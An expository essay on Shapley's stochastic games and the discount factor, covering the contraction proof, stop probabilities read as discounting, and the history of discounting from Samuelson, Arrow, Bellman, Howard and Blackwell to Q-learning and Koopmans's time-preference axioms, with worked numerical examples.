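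The players can close the gap by randomising. If the row player picks row 1 with probability 1/4, the average payment is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 against column 1 and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 against column 2. If the column player picks each column half the time, the average is 1.5 against either row. So the row player can guarantee receiving at least 1.5 on average, and the column player can guarantee paying no more than that. This amount is the value of the matrix game, and a player's optimal mix is the set of probabilities that guarantees it.

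John von Neumann's minimax theorem gives every finite matrix of payments such a value, but it does not apply directly to Shapley's game. According to a German review of *Stochastic Games*, there is no upper limit on how long play can last, so each player has infinitely many possible plans.

### Shapley's map and its fixed point

Suppose we have a guess v(l) of how much it is worth to the row player to be in position l. Then in position k the pair of choices i and j is worth

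a(k, i, j) + Σ_l p(l | k, i, j) v(l)

Let v be a list of guesses for the value of each position. For each pair of moves at a position, add the immediate payment to the expected value of the next position according to v. Stopping adds nothing to this sum, because no payments follow it. The sums for each position form a matrix game, and Shapley's map T takes v to the list of the values of these games. T is the Bellman optimality map with the maximum over one player's actions replaced by the value of a matrix game.

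The proof that T is a contraction uses the fact that if two matrices of the same shape differ by at most d in every entry, the values of their games differ by at most d. Suppose the row player plays the second matrix with the mix that is optimal for the first. Against any column, the average payment differs by at most d between the two matrices, so the row player still guarantees at least the first value minus d. The second value is therefore at least the first minus d, and swapping the matrices shows that the first is at least the second minus d. In the example, raising the 3 to 4 raises the value from 1.5 to 1.6, well within the limit of 1.

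Suppose two guesses v and w differ by at most d in every position. The matrices built from them contain the same payments, so their entries differ only in the sums over next positions. The transition probabilities in each sum add up to 1 − s(k, i, j), which is at most 1−s. The entries therefore differ by at most (1−s)d, and so do the matrix values. Since T shrinks differences to at most 1−s times their size, the argument from the one-player case shows that T has exactly one fixed point V, and that repeated application of T converges to V from any guess.

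Applying T t times, starting from zero, gives the value of the game if the players must stop after t steps. Kalogiannis's lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (2021), which follow the 1953 proof, bound the effect of everything after step t by (1−s)^t × M/s. If the example game repeats with a stop probability of 0.1 for every pair of choices, the first three values are 1.5, 2.85 and 4.07. The values approach 15 and come within 0.01 of it after 70 applications.

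### Why the fixed point is the value of the game

The remaining step is to show that the row player can guarantee a total of V(k) from position k, and that the column player can keep the row player from getting more.

Let the row player adopt a stationary strategy. In every position, the row player uses the optimal mix for the matrix built from V. The column player may do anything, including remembering the whole history. Because the mix is optimal for that matrix, at every step

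expected payment now + expected V of the next position ≥ V of the current position

where V counts as 0 once play has stopped. Adding up these inequalities over t steps, as in the one-player proof, cancels every V term except V(k) and the expected V of the position after t steps. That last term is at most (1−s)^t times the largest absolute value in V, so it vanishes as t grows, and the row player receives at least V(k) on average. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the column player can hold the total to V(k). So V(k) is the value of the game that starts in position k, and both players have optimal stationary strategies.

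Shapley's own version, as Kalogiannis sets it out, temporarily changes the rules so that play ends after t steps and the last payment includes a bonus equal to the expected V of the position that would have come next. With the bonus, the stationary strategy guarantees the row player V(k). Removing the bonus and letting play continue reduces the row player's guarantee by an amount proportional to (1−s)^t, which again goes to zero as t grows.

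Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, finishes the proof differently. Once one player has fixed a stationary strategy, the other faces a Markov decision process, in which some stationary strategy is optimal.

The optimal strategies may have to be random, unlike the optimal policies of a Markov decision process. In the repeated example, a row player who always picked the same row would be predictable, just as in a single round.

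The proof also depends on the players' interests being exactly opposed. When they are not, the contraction argument on values no longer works, so Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to the players' strategies instead. The game still has a stationary equilibrium, meaning a set of stationary strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, but it may have several with different payoffs. If two players each receive 1 when both go left, 2 when both go right and nothing otherwise, both going left and both going right are equilibria.

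### From a stop probability to a discount factor

Two special cases connect Shapley's game to reinforcement learning. In *Stochastic Games*, a set of slides on Shapley's paper, Gujar lists both among the applications of the result.

In the first case, the stop probability is the same number s everywhere. Divide each transition probability by 1−s to get q(l | k, i, j), the probability of moving to l given that play continues. The entries of the matrix then become

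a(k, i, j) + (1−s) Σ_l q(l | k, i, j) v(l)

This is an immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, with γ = 1−s. Conversely, any discounted game becomes a stopping game with the same values and optimal strategies if every transition probability is multiplied by γ and play stops with the remaining probability of 1−γ. Vrieze therefore treats discounted games as special cases of games that stop. *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (2012) uses the name "Shapley games" only for the original model, but notes that people often call the whole class discounted stochastic games.

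In the second case, the column player has only one choice in every position, so each matrix has a single column and its value is its largest entry. Shapley's equation becomes the Bellman optimality equation, with transition probabilities that add up to less than 1. Renault (2019) explains in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* that the row player need not randomise, because there is nothing to hide from the opponent. The abstract of *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* calls such an opponent a "dummy" and makes the same reduction for games that never stop.

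A stochastic game also reduces to a decision process for one player when the opponent has more than one action but plays a fixed stationary strategy. Vrieze's proof uses this decision process, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the opponent's mix. If the column player in the repeated example always chooses a column by tossing a fair coin, each row pays 1.5 on average and stops play with probability 0.1. The row player then has a decision process with one state and two actions, both worth 15.

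### A discounted sum is an expected total over a random lifetime

The link between stopping and discounting holds for any sequence of bounded rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and does not depend on games or Bellman equations.

After each reward, toss a biased coin that has nothing to do with the process producing the rewards. With probability γ the stream continues, and with probability 1−γ it stops for good. Let L be the number of rewards received. The first reward always arrives. Reward r_t arrives only if the first t tosses all let the stream continue, which happens with probability γ^t. Because the coin is independent of the rewards, step t contributes γ^t × E[r_t] to the expected total. Adding up the steps gives

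E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(L−1)] = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

The right-hand side is the expected discounted return. Swapping the sum and the expectation is valid because the absolute values of the terms add up to at most Rmax/(1−γ).

The lifetime L has a geometric distribution, equal to n with probability γ^(n−1) × (1−γ). Its average is 1/(1−γ), which is the effective horizon. In the near-and-far example at γ = 0.9, someone who takes the far option survives the three-step wait with probability 0.729 and then receives ten payments of 2 on average, so the expected total is 14.58, as before.

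*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) credits the identity to a 1994 textbook by Martin Puterman and describes an equivalent construction. It adds a state with no reward and no exit, and every other state leads to it with probability 1−γ at each step. This turns the discounted process into an undiscounted one that ends. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) uses this construction to argue that the undiscounted setting is more general, since it can also describe systems with states from which the process may never end. Without a guaranteed chance of stopping, however, the contraction is lost.

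The rewards can also be replaced by a single payment when play stops. The last reward before the stop is r_t with probability γ^t × (1−γ), so multiplying it by 1/(1−γ) gives the same expected amount as adding up all the rewards along the way. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its reward this way. The same method turns a Shapley game into a game that pays only at the end. A payment of 3 with a stop probability of 0.1 becomes a payment of 30 that the row player receives only if play stops there. Games that pay only at the end are Hugh Everett's recursive games. According to *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*, Everett showed that they include Shapley's games.

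The identity holds only for averages. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is always 10. The total over a random lifetime also averages 10, but it is 1 with probability 0.1 and more than 20 with probability 0.12, and its standard deviation is about 9.5. Someone who dislikes risk would therefore prefer the discounted return.

### When stopping depends on the players' choices

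The coin in the proof was independent of everything the decision maker did. Shapley's model allows the stop probability to differ for each position and each pair of choices. The game with payments 3 and 0 in row 1 and 1 and 2 in row 2 shows how much this matters.

Suppose there is only one position, so after each round the game either repeats with the same matrix or stops. If it stops with probability 0.1 whatever the players choose, Shapley's equation is V = 1.5 + 0.9V, so V = 1.5/0.1 = 15. The row player picks row 1 with probability 1/4, as in the one-shot game.

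Now raise the stop probability to 0.5 where the payment is 3, and leave the other three at 0.1. The value drops to 10. To check, put V = 10 into the matrix:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Row 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 |

Row 2 is better in both columns, so the row player always picks it. The column player replies with column 1, losing 10 instead of 11. The matrix's value is 10, the number we put in, so 10 is the fixed point. The row player now gives up the row with the largest payment and collects 1 at every step, for ten steps on average.

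Against column 1, row 1 pays 2 more than row 2 but adds 0.4 to the chance of stopping. With a future worth 10, that extra chance reduces expected future payments by 4. If the row player kept the old mix against column 1, the average payment would still be 1.5, but the average stop probability would be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. Because the game has a single position, the expected total is the average payment per step divided by the average stop probability, so the old mix guarantees only 1.5/0.2 = 7.5.

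No common discount factor can reproduce this change. A common γ adds the same amount, γV, to every entry of the matrix, which leaves the optimal mixes unchanged. The row player would pick row 1 a quarter of the time whether γ is 0.5 or 0.99.

The row player's strategy changes in a way that is hard to guess when the stop probability for the payment of 3 rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

| Stop probability where the payment is 3 | Value | Probability of row 1 | Probability of column 1 |
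|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 12.68 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 11.31 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 10 | anything up to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

At first, the row player picks row 1 more often as the risk of stopping there rises. The optimal mix has to leave the column player indifferent between the columns. A higher stop probability lowers the column player's expected total payment in column 1, so the row player has to lower it in column 2 too, by playing the row with the 0 more often. Once the stop probability passes 0.3, row 1 is worse than row 2 in both columns, so the row player has no reason to play it. The switch comes at 0.3 because repeating the payment of 3 until play stops is then worth 3/0.3 = 10, the same as repeating the payment of 1 at a stop probability of 0.1.

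The value in the second row of the table is exactly 30 − 10√3, which is irrational even though every payment and probability in the game is rational. Vrieze observes the same in another game. This can't happen in a Markov decision process, because the optimal values solve a set of linear equations.

A deadline changes the strategy again. If the payment of 3 still has a stop probability of 0.5 but play must also end after a known number of steps, applying T from zero gives values of 1.5, 2.76, 3.79, 4.61 and 5.22 for one to five remaining steps. Row 1 can pay 2 more than row 2, but doing so lowers the chance of continuing by 0.4, so row 1 is worth playing only while the future is worth less than 2 / 0.4 = 5. The row player therefore avoids row 1 until five steps remain, when the future after the current step is worth 4.61, and includes it in the mix from then on.

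### Discount factors that depend on the state and the action

Vrieze converts unequal stop probabilities into interest rates that vary with the position and the players' choices, using the formula 1/(1 + rate) = 1 − stop probability. A stop probability of 0.1 gives an interest rate of 11 percent per step, and one of 0.5 gives 100 percent. With a dummy opponent, Shapley's general model is a Markov decision process with a variable discount factor γ(x, a) that is at most 1−s, where s is the smallest stop probability.

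*Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) studies games in which the discount factor varies with the state and either player can also choose to end the game, whereas Shapley's players can only influence the probability of stopping. The paper proves that these games, like Shapley's, have a value and an equilibrium.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* keeps the ordinary discount factor γ and adds a continuation probability that depends on the state and action. A reward counts only if the process has survived both chances of stopping. With γ = 0.99 and a continuation probability of 0.9, each step multiplies the weight of later rewards by 0.891. The paper considers two ways to treat a failure to continue. Either decisions end at the failure, or the program keeps making decisions until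 the geometric lifetime set by γ ends, but later rewards no longer count. Shapley's model has only the first, because nobody moves after play has stopped.

Many practical problems end in ways the decision maker can influence. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* warns that a constant γ may describe them inaccurately. If nobody rescued the can-collecting robot when its battery ran out, searching on a low battery would end its work with probability 0.4, while recharging would never end it. A constant γ would give both actions the same chance of ending the robot's work.

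### A chance of ending where later authors have impatience

Shapley's model discounts future payments because play may stop, whereas many later authors discount them because players are impatient. Shapley's players value a payment of 1 fifty steps from now exactly as much as a payment of 1 today, provided that play gets that far. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) interprets the discount rate both as the players' degree of impatience and as the probability of stopping after each stage. Vrieze instead explains the discount factor by inflation and interest. All of these interpretations lead to the same equation when the rate is constant, so we can't tell from the mathematics which one a modeller has in mind.

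The stopping interpretation makes it possible to estimate γ from data. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process, sampled once an hour, that has a 70 percent chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so γ has to satisfy γ^175,000 = 0.7, which gives about 0.999998. The average lifetime is then about 56 years. At γ = 0.99, the same process would last 100 hours on average.

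The paper calls geometric discounting a coarse model of a finite lifetime. One reason is that a single γ implies a constant stop probability, which cannot represent ageing. A plant that has already run for 20 years would have the same 70 percent chance of running another 20 as it had when new. Shapley's model can describe wear because the position can include the plant's age, and the stop probability can rise with it.

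Impatience and a chance of ending can also occur together. Someone who discounts by 0.95 per step and survives each step with probability 0.9 weights a reward t steps away by 0.855^t. A patient decision maker with a survival probability of 0.855 would make the same choices, so an observer would need separate evidence about survival to tell the two apart.

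## Who first put a discount factor into sequential decisions

Samuelson published the exponential formula for utility over time in 1937, and by 1951 three researchers had put a discount factor into a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. Today's texts credit later papers and disagree about which one. *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (Dohmen and Trivedi, 2023) credits Shapley's 1953 paper with introducing exponential discounting, while the lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* credit Blackwell's 1965 paper with bringing it into Markov decision processes.

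Part of the disagreement comes from the word "discounting", which can refer to four different contributions:

- the exponential formula for weighting future rewards
- the discounted recursion, now called the Bellman equation
- the proof that this recursion has only one solution, even when it includes a choice of the best action
- the general theory of one decision maker, with algorithms and a proof that some stationary policy is optimal

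### An interest rate in a stockroom

The recursion appears in *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951), a paper on how much stock an organisation should keep when demand in each period is random. The organisation follows a rule with two numbers, a reordering point and a maximum. It orders nothing while the stock is above the reordering point, and otherwise orders enough to reach the maximum. It pays a fixed cost for each order, a storage cost for each unit, and a penalty if demand exceeds the stock.

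They wrote l(y) for the expected loss in a period that starts with stock y. A loss t periods away counts γ^t as much as a loss now, where

γ = 1/(1 + ρ)

and ρ is the market rate of interest. (They wrote α for γ.) An interest rate of 5 percent per period gives γ = 0.952. They noted that an organisation that does not work for profit would have to settle on γ in some other way. This mattered in their case, since they wrote the paper at a logistics conference at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute that worked for the Air Force.

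The present value of all expected losses, over an endless future, is L(y) = l₀(y) + γl₁(y) + γ²l₂(y) + …, where l_t(y) is the expected loss t periods from now. Splitting off the first loss gives

L(y) = l(y) + γ E[L(next stock)]

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed stationary policy, with losses in place of rewards. It appeared in July 1951, more than two years before *Stochastic Games* came out in October 1953.

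Here is a small case. A shop sells one item in half of all weeks and nothing in the others. Holding an item costs 1 a week, an order costs 4, and the shop orders two items whenever it has none. A week that starts with no stock therefore costs 6, a week that starts with one item costs 1, and a week that starts with two costs 2. At γ = 0.9 the equations are

L(0) = 6 + 0.9 × (½L(1) + ½L(2))

L(1) = 1 + 0.9 × (½L(0) + ½L(1))

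L(2) = 2 + 0.9 × (½L(1) + ½L(2))

The solution is L(0) = 27.6, L(1) = 24.4 and L(2) = 23.6. If the shop ordered only one item at a time, L(0) would be 32, so the larger order is better. The two rules tie at γ = 0.5, and below that the smaller order is better, because the saving on future orders counts for less.

### What Arrow, Harris and Marschak proved

For a fixed ordering rule, Arrow and colleagues turned the recursion into an equation from renewal theory, the mathematics of events that recur at random intervals. They showed that the equation has only one solution that stays bounded on every finite interval. In that solution, (1−γ)L(0) is the expected discounted cost from one order to the next, divided by the expected discounted number of periods between orders. For the shop at γ = 0.9, this is 9.12/3.31 = 2.76, so L(0) = 27.6.

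This proof shows that one given rule has a unique value. The recursion contains no minimum over actions. Arrow and colleagues assumed the two-number form of the rule, solved for the losses, and then looked for the best two numbers by setting derivatives to zero. They minimised L(0), the loss from an empty stock, and gave a partial argument that small initial stocks would lead to the same numbers. They had no general proof that one rule is best from every starting stock, which the later theory of Markov decision processes supplies.

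They also showed that the discount factor could be removed. If γ tends to 1 under a fixed rule, L(0) becomes infinite, but (1−γ)L(0) does not. Multiplying the series for L(0) by 1−γ and collecting terms gives

(1−γ)L(0) = l₀ + γ(l₁ − l₀) + γ²(l₂ − l₁) + …

As γ approaches 1, the differences on the right add up to the limit of l_t, the long-run expected loss per period. Under mild conditions on demand, this limit does not depend on the initial stock. For the shop, (1−γ)L(0) is 2.76 at γ = 0.9, 2.525 at γ = 0.99, and 2.5 in the limit. An order of two items lasts four weeks on average and costs 10 (4 for the order and 6 for storage), which is also 2.5 a week. Arrow and colleagues offered this average as a criterion for anyone who did not want to use a discount factor.

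### Massé's reservoirs

Recursive planning under uncertainty is older than the 1951 paper. In a footnote, Arrow and colleagues regretted that they had learned of the "important work" of Pierre Massé, a French hydroelectric engineer, only after finishing their own. Klein (2007), in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*, describes the problem Massé faced in 1939 and 1940, when coal was very scarce in France. Each month the managers of the electricity network had to decide how much water to release from the reservoirs. They could use water to save coal immediately or keep it back to save coal later, but nobody knew how much rain and snow would come.

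Massé's rule compares the benefit of releasing a little more water with the expected benefit of keeping it, which he found by working backwards from the future, month by month. He formulated the method in 1940 and published it in 1944. Klein treats it and the 1951 paper as independent discoveries, but lists a discount rate among the known quantities only for the 1951 paper. Massé therefore has a strong claim to the recursion, but not to the discount factor in it.

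### Bellman's equations without a discount factor

Richard Bellman also worked at RAND. According to excerpts from his autobiography collected by his colleague Dreyfus, he began working on multistage decisions in the summer of 1949 and chose the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950. Shapley cited Bellman's 1952 article on the subject.

Bellman (1953), in *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, starts with a quantity x that one divides into two parts, y and x−y. The parts earn g(y) and h(x−y), and then shrink to ay and b(x−y), where a and b are less than 1. The process repeats with what is left. The best total return f satisfies

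f(x) = max over y of [ g(y) + h(x−y) + f(ay + b(x−y)) ]

Bellman's equation includes the maximum that is missing from the 1951 inventory recursion, but it has no discount factor, so future returns count in full. The sum stays finite because the resource runs down, and Bellman's theorem requires the returns from the shrinking quantity to have a finite sum. Under this and some other conditions, the equation has exactly one continuous solution that is 0 at x = 0.

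A shrinking quantity can have the same effect as discounting. If the return is the square root of the quantity used, and the quantity falls to 81 percent of its previous value at every step, then the return falls to 90 percent, just as a constant return does when discounted with γ = 0.9. With other return functions, the weights would not generally be powers of a single number.

Bellman, in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, a survey published in 1954, used the same allocation problem and added one in which the future depends on survival. The owner of two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, has one delicate machine. In Anaconda the machine digs out a fraction r of the gold with probability p, and otherwise breaks for good and digs nothing. Bonanza has its own fraction and probability. If x is the gold in Anaconda and y the gold in Bonanza, using the machine in Anaconda is worth

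p × [ rx + f((1−r)x, y) ]

The probability p multiplies all later gains, as a discount factor would, but p differs between the two mines. Suppose each mine holds 100 units of gold. In Anaconda the machine survives with probability 0.9 and digs out a tenth of the gold, and in Bonanza it survives with probability 0.5 and digs out half. The expected immediate gain is 9 in Anaconda and 25 in Bonanza. But going to Anaconda and then Bonanza yields an expected 9 + 0.9 × 25 = 31.5, while the opposite order yields 25 + 0.5 × 9 = 29.5. Both orders leave the same chance of a working machine and the same amount of gold in the mines, so Anaconda should come first.

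This is close to Shapley's model, in which the stop probability also depends on the players' choices. Bellman gave the survey as a lecture on 3 September 1953, a month before Shapley's paper appeared, and it was printed in 1954. *The theory of dynamic programming* lists both Shapley's *Stochastic Games* and the inventory paper by Arrow and colleagues in its references.

*A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957), whose title is closest to the modern name of the model, has no discounting either. Its example is a machine that can break down or turn out defective items. At each stage the operator decides whether to keep producing, inspect some part or replace it. The best total return over N steps comes from choosing the decision that maximizes the immediate return plus the expected best total over the remaining N−1 steps. Without a discount factor, this total usually grows without limit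 as N increases. Bellman proved that it grows like N × r, where r is the highest long-run return per step that any fixed policy achieves. The proof assumes that every transition has a probability above some positive minimum, though Bellman said this condition could be relaxed a good deal.

Bellman's book *Dynamic Programming* appeared in the same year. Rawat describes its objective as cumulative reward over a finite or infinite horizon, and credits the book with the phrase "curse of dimensionality", which describes how a problem grows when one plans all its steps at once. Bellman's main contribution was to split a plan into one decision and an optimal continuation, a method that works with or without a discount factor.

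Shapley's contraction proof of 1953 combined an optimisation inside the recursion, a factor below 1 on future payoffs, and a unique solution that follows from that factor. Nothing in these papers shows that Shapley took the factor from Arrow and colleagues. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, names Shapley and Blackwell among the staff and associates of RAND in these years, so the idea could easily have reached Shapley. But Shapley's factor is the probability that play continues, whereas Arrow and colleagues' factor comes from an interest rate.

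### Howard's catalogues and Blackwell's theorems

Ronald Howard came to discounting through a business problem. In *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes*, he recalled a study of which customers should receive catalogues from the retailer Sears, Roebuck. The model had about 50 states and one transition per season. The reward was the extra profit from a customer minus the cost of the catalogues mailed. Value iteration gave the best policy under two criteria, discounted present value and average reward. The policy gave up some immediate profit to move customers into better states, and its predicted gain was a few percent, or several million dollars a year.

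Howard suspected that he could find the best policy without value iteration, and after about six months he had developed policy iteration. He presented it in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Studies in discrete dynamic programming* (Howard, 1958), and then in a book, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (Howard, 1960). Because the Sears work was confidential, the book had to use invented examples. Rawat mentions a toymaker, a taxi driver who works in three zones of a city, and the replacement of a car.

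Bellman had published a similar method in 1953. When asked, Howard said he had not known of Bellman's ideas on policy iteration, but that his adviser, Dr. Kimball, might have known of them and influenced him indirectly. Bellman's method evaluates an initial policy once and then improves the resulting values by repeatedly applying the optimality equation, while Howard's evaluates each new policy in full before the next improvement.

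Discounting in Markov decision processes predates 1965. Blackwell used a discount factor in a 1962 paper and credited the discounted case to Howard's book. His new results in that paper concern the case γ = 1, which he treated as a limit of discounted problems.

Blackwell then worked on how general the theory could be. In a 1964 paper listed in Celebratio, an online archive of mathematicians' works, he asked whether remembering the past can help a decision maker whose income depends only on the present state and action. He found that it sometimes can, but not if past and present follow a known probability distribution. Later authors cite his 1965 paper for discounting itself, perhaps because of its title, *Discounted Dynamic Programming*.

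### From known models to learning

All of these methods need the transition probabilities. Howard's study was possible only because Sears kept customer records on the Addressograph, an address-printing machine, and special runs of it supplied the probabilities. Reinforcement learning kept the discounted recursion but used experience in place of known probabilities.

Richard Sutton's 1988 paper on temporal-difference learning showed how to correct a prediction by comparing it with the next one. It covers predictions of a discounted sum, for which the target is the reward just received plus γ times the next prediction. Christopher Watkins's 1989 thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, extended this approach from prediction to choice with an algorithm called Q-learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the discounted return from taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards.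 After a reward r and a move to state y, it changes the estimate to

Q(x, a) + η × [ r + γ × max over b of Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) ]

where η is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose the can-collecting robot has estimated 10 for searching on a high battery. It searches, receives a reward of 2 and ends up with a low battery, where its best estimate is 12. At γ = 0.9 the new evidence points to 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. With η = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to 10.28.

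Dohmen and Trivedi state the convergence theorem that Watkins and Peter Dayan published in 1992. The estimates converge to the correct values, with probability 1, if the program tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum allows the program to correct any initial error, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die out.

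Arrow and colleagues took the discount factor from the market interest rate, and Shapley took it from the chance of ending set by the rules of the game. Some later problems have neither, and the designer adds γ as part of the solution method to keep sums finite. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* calls this "artificial discounting".

### Which credit fits

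| Contribution | Who | What γ stood for |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential formula for utility over time | Samuelson, 1937 | A person's preference between now and later |
| Discounted recursion for a repeated decision under uncertainty | Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951 | An interest rate |
| Unique solution of a discounted recursion with optimisation inside it | Shapley, 1953 | The chance that play continues |
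| Algorithms and general theory for one decision maker | Howard, 1960; Blackwell, 1962 and 1965 | The present value of later income |

These are the earliest cases among the works discussed here, but an older one may have gone unnoticed, just as the RAND group did not know of Massé's work for years.

Shapley deserves credit for discounted games and for the uniqueness proof, but not for exponential discounting in general. Dohmen and Trivedi add a second inaccuracy by citing him for a formula that expresses time preference, which Shapley's players do not have. Blackwell's 1965 paper is the right source for the general theory, but Howard's book had already used a discount factor in Markov decision processes.

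Other recent papers divide the credit more finely. *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* (2024) credits Shapley with the proof for discounted games and describes Bellman's work on the one-player model as concurrent. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) does the same and adds that a 1957 work by Bellman contains the first algorithm for discounted Markov decision processes. *A Markovian Decision Process* can't support that claim, because its recursion has no discount factor. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces the model to the inventory problems of the late 1940s and the 1950s, and credits F. d'Epenoux's 1960 paper with the linear program for the discounted case.

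## The discount factor as a measure of time preference

In Samuelson's 1937 formula, γ describes how strongly a person prefers satisfaction now to satisfaction later. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, points out that the 1937 paper is mainly about measuring utility, the satisfaction a person gets from consumption, rather than about time preference. Samuelson called it arbitrary to assume that people maximise a discounted sum. Tjalling Koopmans later worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for the formula to describe them.

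### Koopmans's premises

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, began with consumption programs, which are endless sequences x₁, x₂, x₃, … of what a person consumes in each period. Nothing is random, and the person can rank any two programs. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* notes that only the ranking matters, so any numbers that preserve it can serve as the utility U. Koopmans assumed the following:

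- **Continuity.** If two programs differ only slightly in every period, their utilities differ only slightly.
- **Sensitivity.** A change in first-period consumption alone can change a program's utility.
- **Separability of present and future.** Which of two first-period options is better does not depend on what follows, and which of two futures is better does not depend on the first period.
- **Stationarity.** If two programs have the same first period, deleting it and starting the rest one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.
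- **Extremes.** There is a best program and a worst one.

These premises yield only a recursive utility:

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …))

Separability lets us give the first period its own score, u(x₁), and rank the futures independently of that period. By stationarity, that ranking is the same as if each future began today, so U can score the futures too. The function V combines the two scores and increases with each.

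The discounted sum is the special case V = u + γU, but many other functions satisfy the same premises. Suppose consumption is 0, 1 or 2 in each period and V = x + b(x)U, with b(0) = 0.9, b(1) = 0.86 and b(2) = 0.75, so the future counts for less after higher consumption. If nothing follows, someone with these preferences prefers 2 then 0 (worth 2) to 1 then 1 (worth 1.86). If both are followed by consumption of 2 in every later period, which is worth 8, the same person prefers 1 then 1, by 7.78 to 7.40. A discounted sum can't produce this switch, because the later periods would add the same amount to both options.

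To get the discounted sum, Koopmans added one more premise: the ranking of options for the first two periods together must not depend on what follows. The person in the example violates it. With this premise, utility becomes a sum of separate scores, u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …. Such scores are unique apart from a common scale and added constants. By stationarity, u₂(x₁) + u₃(x₂) + … must rank programs exactly as the original sum does, so each period's score is the previous period's score times a fixed number γ:

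U = u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

The premises imply impatience without assuming it. If γ were 1 or more, a tiny improvement in every period would add an infinite amount to utility, which continuity rules out. For recursive utilities in general, Koopmans proved impatience only for certain broad classes of programs.

Even when all the premises hold, γ applies to utility, not money. If someone with γ = 1 has utility equal to the square root of consumption, and will consume 100 this year and 121 next year, an extra unit adds 0.050 to their utility this year but only 0.045 next year. They would rather have the unit now, and an observer who looked only at money would infer a discount factor of 0.91.

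### Time consistency

Stationarity concerns two programs that a person compares on the same day. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked whether someone who makes a plan today will still want to carry it out when its later steps arrive.

Suppose a person gives a reward t days away the weight d(t), whatever today's date is. Their choice between one reward after t days and a larger one after t + 1 days then depends on the ratio d(t+1)/d(t). As the days pass, t shrinks but the two rewards stay the same, so the person is sure never to change their choice only if the ratio is the same for every t. If we call that ratio γ and set d(0) = 1, then d(t) = γ^t. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, credit this result to Strotz and prove it for discrete steps.

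The best-known alternative to exponential discounting is hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + kt). The table compares a reward of 100 on one day with a reward of 110 on the day after, under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.9.

| Days until the 100 | 100, hyperbolic | 110 a day later, hyperbolic | 100, γ = 0.9 | 110 a day later, γ = 0.9 |
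|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.29 | 15.28 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
| 5 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 59.05 | 58.46 |
| 0 | 100.00 | 91.67 | 100.00 | 99.00 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the 110 as long as the 100 is more than five days away, but switches to the 100 once it is closer than that. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 prefers the 100 at every distance, because 0.9 × 110 is 99, and one with any γ above 0.91 always prefers the 110.

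A decision maker who keeps changing plans can end up with nothing. Lattimore and Hutter use Hutter's problem, in which a reward grows with waiting and can be collected only once. Their agent gives full weight to rewards on this step and the next and ignores everything later. At every step, collecting on the next one looks better, so the agent never collects, whereas an agent with γ = 0.9 stops waiting after a few steps. Game programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead weight rewards similarly, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards like these. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in γ^t, cause only small losses.

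The argument for γ^t assumed that weights depend only on the delay. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption and allow a different list of weights for each date on which the agent decides. Plans are then consistent exactly when each day's list, over the dates still to come, is a multiple of the first day's list. Any fixed list of weights on calendar dates therefore gives consistent plans. For example, suppose day n has weight 1/(1 + 0.2n), counted from a fixed day 0. A reward of 110 on day 31 beats 100 on day 30 when judged on day 0, and it still does on day 30 because the weights of those dates have not changed. The agent would choose 100 on day 0 over 110 on day 1, but this is consistent with the plan because it concerns different dates.

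When the weight on a reward is tied to its date, the best action may depend on the date as well as the state. Some designers of artificial agents see this as an advantage. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a weighting that keeps plans consistent while the agent's effective horizon grows with its age. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results from γ^t to date-tied weights that shrink faster than exponentially.

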